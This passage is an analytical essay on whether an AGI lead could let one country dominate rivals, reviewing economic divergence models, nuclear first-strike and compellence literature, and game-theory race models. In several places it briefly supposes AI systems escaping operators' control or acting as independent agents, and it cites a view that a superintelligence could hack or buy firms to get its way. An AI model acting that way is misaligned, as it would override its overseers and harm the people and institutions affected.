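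In the remaining runs, the gaps widen but income never reaches the 100-fold mark. After 20 years, the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer than its rival. Sytsma classes these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still growing, but a government with a 30% lead could hardly dictate to its rival.

#### How often the result depends on an intelligence explosion

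Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 have a positive λx, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. In 80 others, the leader keeps investing its extra income in hardware that its rival can't afford. The development flywheel alone produces only two, because hardware soon limits how widely AI can be used.

Most of the dominance in these results comes from the range Sytsma chose for λx, so the shares are not probabilities. He chose values evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, which means about 62% of his runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start. Any positive λx makes the gaps widen in this model, because λz is always negative and the determinant condition then can't hold.

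About 78% of the runs with an intelligence explosion reach the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without one. The overall chance of reaching the gap would therefore be about 13% if the chance of an intelligence explosion were 10%, and about 42% if it were 50%. Both overall estimates still rely on Sytsma's ranges for everything else.

Those ranges also favour divergence. He had no data for β and ρ, so he tried the full range from 0 to 1. When both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is larger than the product of the fastest decay rates he allows (about 0.11), so a technology lead of this kind would widen as long as hardware was plentiful. If the true values of β and ρ were nearer 0.1, most leads would shrink unless there was an intelligence explosion.

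His upper limit for λx is also doubtful. He starts from an estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times faster, then assumes that half of this progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. On these assumptions, the leader would pull away at a rate of about 0.5 a year. But in the equation λx multiplies the existing gap, so it produces that rate only when the gap is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. His method understates the effect for smaller gaps and overstates it for larger ones.

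Gaps of 100-fold seem rather extreme compared with the results of Sytsma's earlier model. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compared an economy that uses autonomous AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool. The economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average and was about 3.6 times as large by 2045, although a few runs gave far bigger differences. In that model, a rival that had no AGI for 20 years would usually be much poorer, but not 100 times poorer.

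### What a follower can do about it

Sytsma next took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond when the leader became five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and construction. In "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on platforms. The table shows how often each policy prevented the 100-fold gap within the 20 years.

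| Policy and cause of the lead | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial, no intelligence explosion | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, no intelligence explosion | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Without an intelligence explosion, the follower also has more time. The median time to a 100-fold gap is about 14.5 years, compared with about 10 years with an explosion, although in a few explosion cases the gap opens in only three. Sytsma thinks denial succeeds so often without an explosion because it weakens several links at once in the chain from income to hardware, deployment and better technology.

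Denial does badly against an intelligence explosion partly because of how Sytsma defined denial. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx can be as high as 0.50. A policy that lowers λx from 0.30 to 0.24 doesn't stop the explosion. His results therefore show that small changes to research speed don't stop an explosion, which is a less surprising finding than that nothing would.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with an intelligence explosion provide some support for this. In those runs, strong denial succeeds about 25% of the time if the follower starts early, and the success rate drops quickly if the follower waits. Force matters a lot in the other runs, where tripling the strength of denial at the same fivefold gap raises its success rate from 30% to 93%. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 80 runs.

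It's also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. Export controls work when a country or its allies sell something the other side can't replace, and a country with a fifth of its rival's income may have little to withhold. It would have more to withhold before the gap opened, but it would also know less then about whether a gap was coming. A government that took Sytsma's advice to prepare for a rapid response could easily act against a lead that would have faded by itself.

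### What the model leaves out

Sytsma's model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour in every job. In an appendix, he weakens this assumption and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible. But while people still do much of the work, each additional AI agent adds less to output, which weakens the feedback from deployment. His main model therefore probably makes the leader pull away too fast early in the transition, when a small lead is easiest to reverse.

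He also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want, so they never fail badly or escape control. This affects the comparison between countries because a leader that uses AI everywhere as fast as possible would be the first to suffer if it proved unreliable. A serious accident could reduce the leader's income or turn its public against AI, and a follower might benefit from seeing which uses went wrong.

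Sytsma's model doesn't make catching up easier as the gap grows, although a country that is far behind usually has more to copy. He acknowledges that with this effect added, the gap would become very large but would no longer grow without limit. He also leaves out alliances, third countries and most trade, so the follower can't buy the leader's AI or combine its resources with anyone else's.

His model also leaves out any strengths the follower might have. In the simulation in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), the United States keeps a stable lead over China while AI is a tool that assists workers. Once AI can produce things independently, growth depends more on the number of AI agents and how quickly they improve, and China narrows the gap. This result assumes that China's population of agents will grow fast. Still, it suggests that AGI could shift the advantage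 from the country that invents it to the country that can run the most AI agents.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and accepts that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

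Today, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and the new workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then accelerate. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose that one country starts with twice the output of another and grows at 3% a year, while the smaller one grows at 1.5%. After 20 years, it is 3.5 times as large as the other, and after 30 years it is 11 times as large. Soon after year 33 its output becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits slow it down.

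Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half. He thinks the United States might reach that level, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. An eightfold rise in the share itself would give an impossible 200%, but the 70% figure works if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

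No country makes everything it needs, and semiconductors in particular depend on firms in many countries. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be expensive. But he thinks a country might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance if output were doubling every year or faster. It could also separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better terms.

#### Why selling AI abroad would spread the lead

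The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader. AGI supplies thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American companies would make the most money by combining their AI with, for example, German factories. The resulting robots would be in Germany and could build more there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make.

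If Davidson is right, selling AI to other countries helps them build their own industries. This creates a problem for Anthropic's scenario in which the United States gains influence because the world economy depends on American AI. A country could keep its best technology at home to outgrow its rivals, or export it to make them dependent, but doing one makes the other harder.

Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He can imagine a small group making that effort after a coup, or the United States and its allies extending their chip controls to exclude authoritarian countries. In the second case, the winner would be a coalition, and the United States would need to keep its partners' consent. The partners might worry about the precedent, since a majority of the coalition could later exclude the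 minority.

Davidson also argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking control of solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The country would still need to get far ahead of the others beforehand, unless being first allowed it to take much more than its share. Davidson leaves open whether it would.

### How fast rivals could copy

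Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks Davidson overestimates copying. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he argues that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If China were advancing 100 times faster than normal, American engineers would still need months or years to copy a Chinese product, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets.

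Davidson answers that other countries would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying as much as invention. Much of their disagreement is about whether a follower gets comparable AI soon enough. Using the pace of *AI 2027*, Davidson estimates that a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times faster. He concedes that in that case a country using the second-best AI might well copy too slowly to catch up.

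They still disagree about what happens next. Davidson expects rapid progress in software to run out eventually, after which others would get equally good AI. If building robots and factories took many more years, these others could catch up. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have most of the world's useful industry by then. Davidson also thinks that firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would have bargaining power, because they could wait a few months and work with the second-placed AI company instead. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligence could overcome this by buying the firms, hacking them or hiring away their staff.

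Their argument depends on how fast a follower can copy and how fast robots and factories can multiply, and nobody has measured either speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a figure for the first. In its model, a follower advances through its own research and by copying, and copying closes 10.6% of the remaining gap in AI capability each month. A follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from copying and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely.

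As the gap closes, the follower has less left to copy, so catching up takes longer than the original lead, and copying can't take the follower past the leader. In a simplified version of the model, where both countries' own research moves at a constant speed, a leader with faster research stays ahead indefinitely, but the gap settles at a fixed size. This outcome seems at least as plausible as the others, though neither side of the debate pays much attention to it.

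Gan assumes much faster copying than Sytsma does. At Gan's rate, copying alone would close about 72% of the gap in a year if the leader stood still, compared with 26% at the fastest rate in Sytsma's simulations. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Gan's is about AI capability and Sytsma's is about technology across the economy. Gan's rate follows from assuming a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. In a simpler version of the calculation, copying accounts for 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months and 58% if it is eight months.

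### Economic size and control over other countries

A country could have an enormous income lead without dictating to anyone. Sytsma describes a decisive economic advantage as a capacity for dominance, separate from the political intention to use it, and he doesn't claim that the richer side could compel the poorer one. The leading government might spend its new wealth at home or share it.

Davidson, too, sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. In an exchange that Davidson added to the LessWrong discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objects that greater wealth doesn't give a country control over rivals with nuclear weapons. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't impose its will on either country.

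## Whether a lead could compel a nuclear-armed rival

A country with a lead in AI could compel a nuclear-armed rival only if the lead let it take away the rival's ability to retaliate or apply pressure that nuclear weapons can't deter. Aschenbrenner expects a lead to do both. Several specialists in nuclear strategy doubt this, mainly because a disarming attack has to work almost perfectly the first time anyone tries one.

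### Aschenbrenner's military argument

*Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would then take over physical labour, so the leading country could build what the scientists designed, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

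Aschenbrenner models the resulting victory on the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. Attackers normally need three or five times as many troops as dug-in defenders. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers, yet it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31.

He then extends the argument to nuclear powers, saying that better sensors would find even the quietest submarines. Vast numbers of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He says a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". If AI improved explosively, he thinks a few months might be enough, because the leader could shut down enemy forces by hacking them or threaten every opposing leader with drones.

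The Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive lead, supports the claim about conventional armies but not the one about nuclear forces. An army that loses 3,000 tanks has lost the battle, but a nuclear force can lose 95% of its missiles and still destroy cities. The war is even less useful as an example of dictating policy. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, count the coalition's ultimatum to leave Kuwait as a failed threat, because Iraq rejected it despite being weaker and the coalition had to fight.

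### What disarming a nuclear power would involve

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to defeat it. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), shoot down the missiles launched in reply, or stop the order to launch from getting through.

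#### Submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers mostly have to listen for submarines, which are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar, which may pick up the wake of a moving submarine. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine.

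But most of these drones have little endurance, and a navy can create false targets by playing submarine recordings through underwater speakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also generally stay close to home, where their own forces can protect them. James Fearon, a political scientist writing for Perry World House, passes on a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively.

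Mobile launchers look more vulnerable. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels or under bridges and netting. AI is well suited to searching masses of satellite images for a known type of vehicle. It wouldn't have to pinpoint every truck, because an attacker could bombard the whole area where a truck might be. The smaller that area, the fewer warheads the attack would need.

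Many of the defender's countermeasures are cheap, though. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. Winter-Levy stresses that none of this requires AI as good as the attacker's.

#### Missile defence and command systems

Missile defence has to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them within half an hour of launch. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. AI could get better at telling warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn partly from missile tests, which the other side could stage to mislead it.

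Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a port underwater. Fearon points out that a country unable to keep out smuggled drugs may also be unable to keep out small nuclear devices.

The effect on command systems is the hardest to judge, because nobody outside a few governments knows how vulnerable they are. A cyberattack might delay the order to retaliate while the attacker searched for the weapons. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating vital systems more rigorously from outside networks. He also notes that disrupting communications would only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

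An attacker that disabled a rival's government could trigger the retaliation it was trying to prevent, because some governments have planned for losing their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union designed a system, Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically in similar circumstances.

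### Why destroying most of the weapons may not be enough

Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average, three would survive, and the chance that none did would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). To have a 90% chance of destroying all of them, the attacker would need a chance of more than 99.96% of destroying each one.

If missile defence stopped nine in ten of the surviving weapons, the chance that none got through would rise to about 74%. But the attacker would still face about a one-in-four chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its own territory.

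This calculation treats each weapon's survival as independent, but one mistake by the attacker could save many of them. If the rival had found a way to fool the attacker's sensors, its whole submarine fleet might survive. For the same average number of survivors, shared causes of failure make both complete success and disaster more likely. The attacker couldn't know beforehand which to expect, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire arsenal. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test.

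Strategists disagree about whether a first strike has to destroy a rival's entire arsenal to be useful. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that partial success has little value, since even a surviving tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could make American threats somewhat more believable long before it made a first strike safe.

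### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

Many of these obstacles are partly financial, and Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make them affordable to overcome by the mid-2030s. Pimpale lists six requirements for a disarming attack: stopping the rival from launching on warning, finding its submarines, finding its mobile launchers, destroying its silos, intercepting whatever survives, and overcoming the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

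Pimpale thinks all six are physically possible. Satellites could scan the oceans with radar and lasers, and some lasers can detect submarines up to 200 metres down. A country could keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Very accurate, low-yield weapons might cut the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, a toll he considers within the range of wars that countries are willing to start.

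His economic argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of countering a weapon relative to the cost of adding it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, which favours the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall. That would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the rival could then add cheap decoys. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult on his own evidence. Research and administration account for about 50% to 70% of spending at the two rocket companies he examines, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three.

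The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components, although Pimpale says his forecast doesn't need better robots. He has evidence that some components are overpriced. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But much of that price covers design and testing, spread over very few units. Anyone building tens of thousands of interceptors would already be spreading those costs over far more units, so automating the design work would save less on each one.

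#### Speed and secrecy

Even if Pimpale is too optimistic about costs, a rival might adapt too slowly. In an OpenAI thought experiment, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the newest American missile submarines had first gone on patrol, the science would be 50 years ahead of what planners expected by the end of those submarines' service lives. A navy can't replace its fleet that quickly, but it could gain some time by using decoys or keeping its submarines in better-protected waters.

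Rivals would probably notice a huge satellite constellation or an ocean full of drones in time to respond. They might not notice if the leader got better at using AI to analyse intelligence it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such an improvement could leave a rival's forces temporarily vulnerable without the rival knowing.

A secret advantage is more useful for a surprise attack than for a threat. To coerce its rival, the leading country would have to convince the rival that the rival's weapons were vulnerable, and the rival would then start moving and hiding them. Some of this adaptation may come before any breakthrough. China is already building up its nuclear arsenal, according to CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), and a larger arsenal gives a future attacker more weapons to find.

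### Other routes from AGI to power

CNAS thinks AGI could alter the balance between the United States and China through five mechanisms: military capability, faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. It concludes that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A state would have to use it to produce wealth, power and influence, and this might sometimes not work.

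At least two of these mechanisms, loss of control and political effects, could weaken the leader. The political effects include damage to social cohesion at home, which CNAS wants the US government to prepare for. The effect on information may also be smaller than it sounds. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) argues that no message is persuasive enough to make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. People who suspected that AI had written the message might resist more stubbornly.

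*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), presented to a Senate subcommittee, sets out RAND's list of dangers: wonder weapons, broader shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who learn to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability caused by the race itself. A wonder weapon is a decisive capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a significant advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch a cyberattack in return. But a nuclear-armed rival hit by such an attack might still have working missiles.

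Of the five problems, wonder weapons are the strongest reason to want to reach AGI first. On broader shifts in power, Mitre says the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it first. Fearon thinks wonder weapons and broader power shifts are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race, and worries more about AGI helping terrorists.

He also objects to assuming that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. For example, he isn't sure that nuclear weapons would be among the five most urgent problems if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders. The objection is fair, since no defence can work against an adversary assumed to be capable of anything. It doesn't rule out a weapon nobody has thought of, but governments can hardly plan to dictate terms with one.

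### Why compelling is harder than deterring

Thomas Schelling, who introduced the word compellence, explained why it is usually harder than deterrence. A government can comply with a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and can then claim that it never meant to act. Complying with a compellent threat requires a visible change, usually by a deadline, which makes giving in humiliating. The target also has to believe that complying will end the matter.

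A country with a growing AI lead would find it especially hard to convince its rival that its demands would stop, and harder still as the lead became more decisive. If the rival gave up some weapons this year, the leader could return next year with larger demands and a greater advantage.

Nuclear weapons also make a rival harder to compel. Fearon compares conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. Between nuclear powers, a conflict is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's leader, for instance, plausibly cares more about keeping power than any foreign government cares about removing him. A demand that China disarm or change its political system would threaten what its leaders value most, and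 the more ambitious the demand, the more risk they would probably accept to resist it.

### How often nuclear threats have worked

Nuclear coercion is the closest precedent for coercion with an overwhelming weapon, and its record is poor. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change and threatened to use force. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for challengers without them. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, it succeeded 16% of the time.

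After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for factors such as the stakes and the balance of conventional forces, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so these figures don't prove that having the bomb makes threats less effective. Nuclear states in these data were less likely than other states to make demands about territory or a country's leadership, which is some evidence that they weren't making harder demands.

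Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argue that a threat works best if the challenger can seize what it wants and can carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet both conditions poorly, because they may destroy the territory in dispute and using them to win a concession would provoke worldwide condemnation.

Advanced AI might meet both conditions. A drone army could occupy an island without destroying it, and a cyberattack could close a port while killing few people. This is a good reason to think an AI lead could be more useful for coercion than nuclear weapons have been. Against a nuclear-armed rival, though, the leading country couldn't count on any major attack having only minor consequences for itself.

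#### The ten explicit or implied nuclear threats

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) object that most threats in such datasets had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. They looked only for demands backed by an explicit or implied nuclear threat and found ten since 1945.

| Year | Threat by | Target | Demand | Did the threat succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender unconditionally | Yes |
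| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal region | No: they left, but very likely for other reasons |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain and France | Leave West Berlin | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
| 1969 (June) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | No |
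| 1969 (August) | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes |
| 1969 (October) | United States | Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No: Egypt did so, but very likely for other reasons |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting cross-border terrorism and hand over 20 suspects | No, apart from minimal short-term compliance |

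Three of the ten attempts succeeded, but ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate. Downes and Glaser think a nuclear advantage helps most when it comes as a surprise. A government that knows about its opponent's weapons and stays in a crisis anyway has already decided to run the risk. Japan, by contrast, had not been able to take the atomic bomb into account in 1945.

A country that suddenly revealed an AGI-designed weapon might benefit from a similar shock. But Japan was already losing the war and had no nuclear weapons. The two successful threats against nuclear-armed states involved much narrower demands, and in the Cuban crisis both sides got some of what they wanted. None of the ten challengers asked a nuclear power to give up its whole arsenal.

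### Three earlier leads

#### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it still couldn't dictate to Moscow. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin, and rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. That rejection is evidence against the idea that a country leading in AI could set the rules for everyone else.

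However, Washington never really tested what a nuclear threat could achieve. Downes and Glaser list no American attempt in those years to compel the Soviet Union with a nuclear threat, and they treat the American nuclear signals over Berlin in 1948 as deterrence. The period is better evidence of American restraint than of American power. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public wouldn't tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and they didn't want to start another war.

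An AI lead could be broader than the American nuclear lead of the 1940s. The first atomic bombs were few, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe, whereas the lead Aschenbrenner imagines would cover almost every kind of weapon. But a leader in AI would start from a weaker position than the United States did in 1945 in one respect, because China has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and the Soviet Union had none.

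#### The unipolar 1990s

Amodei has written about using AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a phrase quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*. After the Soviet Union collapsed that year, the United States had no military equal. Yet Sechser and Fuhrmann list American threats that failed even against opponents without nuclear weapons. In 1993, threats failed to make the Bosnian Serbs accept a peace plan. In 1998, they failed to make Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo, Iraq readmit weapons inspectors, or Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden.

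The list contains only failures, so it understates American influence. Haiti's military rulers gave way in 1994 when an American invasion was imminent, and many other governments must have done what the United States wanted without being threatened. Some of the largest gains came through bargaining. Ukraine, for example, agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances and compensation.

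Military victory didn't secure political goals either. Weisiger argues that the later American failures in Iraq and Afghanistan didn't come from a lack of military capacity. AI could weaken this comparison, because a robot army might occupy a country indefinitely without losing soldiers, which would give the leading country's public less reason to demand a withdrawal. The occupied population would still have as much reason to resist, though perhaps less ability.

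#### Britain's industrial lead

Britain's experience shows how much a technological lead can achieve against a country that can't hit back. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), British steamships and guns helped force China to open its ports and give up Hong Kong. Britain had much less success dictating to other European powers. It fought Russia in the Crimean War alongside France and the Ottoman Empire, and in 1864 it couldn't stop Prussia and Austria from taking Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark.

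The comparison with AI works best for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful protector. Fearon notes that a country's ability to resist invasion or coercion depended heavily on its economic size and alliances until nuclear weapons offered another form of protection, which China didn't have in 1839.

### What kind of influence a lead could buy

This evidence supports bargaining from strength better than it supports the other two meanings of dictating foreign policy. In the Cuban crisis, the United States got the missiles removed, but it also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. Ukraine also received something in return for giving up its weapons. A country with better AI could probably drive a harder bargain than it could today, particularly if it had technology the other side wanted.

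Setting the rules for AI would probably take bargaining too. The nuclear non-proliferation regime, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model, had Soviet as well as American support. A rival that refused to join an AI regime could undermine it by supplying AI to other countries.

A country with an AGI lead could plausibly coerce countries without nuclear weapons, and perhaps coerce nuclear powers over matters they don't consider vital. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize or hold marginal territory. Forcing a nuclear power to disarm or accept a new government would be far harder.

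Very fast AI progress is the main reason to doubt this conclusion. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that it could change the calculation, because a rival might have no time to protect its forces. Even then, the leader would have to trust a system it had never tested in war, and persuade the rival to give in before it could adapt or strike first.

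## Game-theory models of how a trailing country responds

A country can't use its lead to dictate terms if its rivals destroy that lead before it is complete. Game theorists study this problem by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither country could do better by changing only its own. The models' predictions range from an unavoidable race to a stable agreement to go slowly, mostly because modellers differ on how bad it would be to lose control of AI or to come second.

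### One model, two dilemmas

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two equal countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. AGI here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. One country gets AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

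A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. To take some invented numbers, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2. When c is only 1, the result is a prisoner's dilemma (American payoffs come first):

| c = 1 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **US: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by accelerating, and the same is true for China. Both therefore accelerate and get a payoff of 5 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. An agreement to slow down would probably fail, because each country would gain by breaking it.

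When c is 3, the game becomes a coordination game of the kind often called a trust dilemma:

| c = 3 | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **US: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **US: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Both countries holding back and both racing are therefore equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each country believes about the other.

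Racing remains an equilibrium partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that two racing countries create no more danger than one. In this example, if the second racer added more than 2 to the shared cost, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption would change the game.

They also assume that coming second is worth something, which doesn't fit a scenario in which the winner dictates to the loser. Suppose B is −6 instead of 2. The gain from accelerating alone rises to 4, which is more than the cost of 3, and the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries race and end up with −1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which countries race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off. A voluntary pause is unlikely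 to help there because it doesn't change the payoffs. A leading country that talks openly about dominating others leads its rivals to expect a lower B, which gives them more reason to race.

### Time and the temptation to cheat

Because real countries can change their pace as they go, Abraham and colleagues add a version in which AGI may arrive in any round, and a country that catches its rival accelerating can respond by accelerating permanently. In the first table, a country that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives before its rival responds and 5 if it arrives afterwards, compared with 6 for keeping the agreement. If only these payoffs matter, cheating is the better choice only when AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the rival can respond. Good monitoring makes an agreement easier to keep because the rival can respond sooner. Agreements are harder to keep during an intelligence explosion,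 when a few months of undetected cheating might decide the race.

Countries also earn money from AI before AGI arrives. If each country chooses a pace and sticks to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where p is the chance that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round, C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With the numbers in the first table, the part in square brackets equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, holding back has to earn about 0.11 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more. A short timeline therefore makes restraint harder. It isn't obvious that holding back would earn more at all, because a country that spent less on safety could probably sell new products sooner.

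Root, also writing for RAND, uses games in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. By contrast, repeated play can help cooperation in the model by Abraham and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that a country can match a rival's faster pace in the next round, but might be unable to respond after successful sabotage.

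Root finds that cooperation to stop AGI from spreading becomes possible once he includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment. Raising c in the other model has broadly the same effect. His equilibrium is worse for a country hoping to dominate, because sabotage could remove its lead before the country had used it, while a rival's racing might only narrow that lead.

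### When one country is already ahead

Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead models a frontrunner and a laggard competing to build superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides. In the harshest version, the loser gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe.

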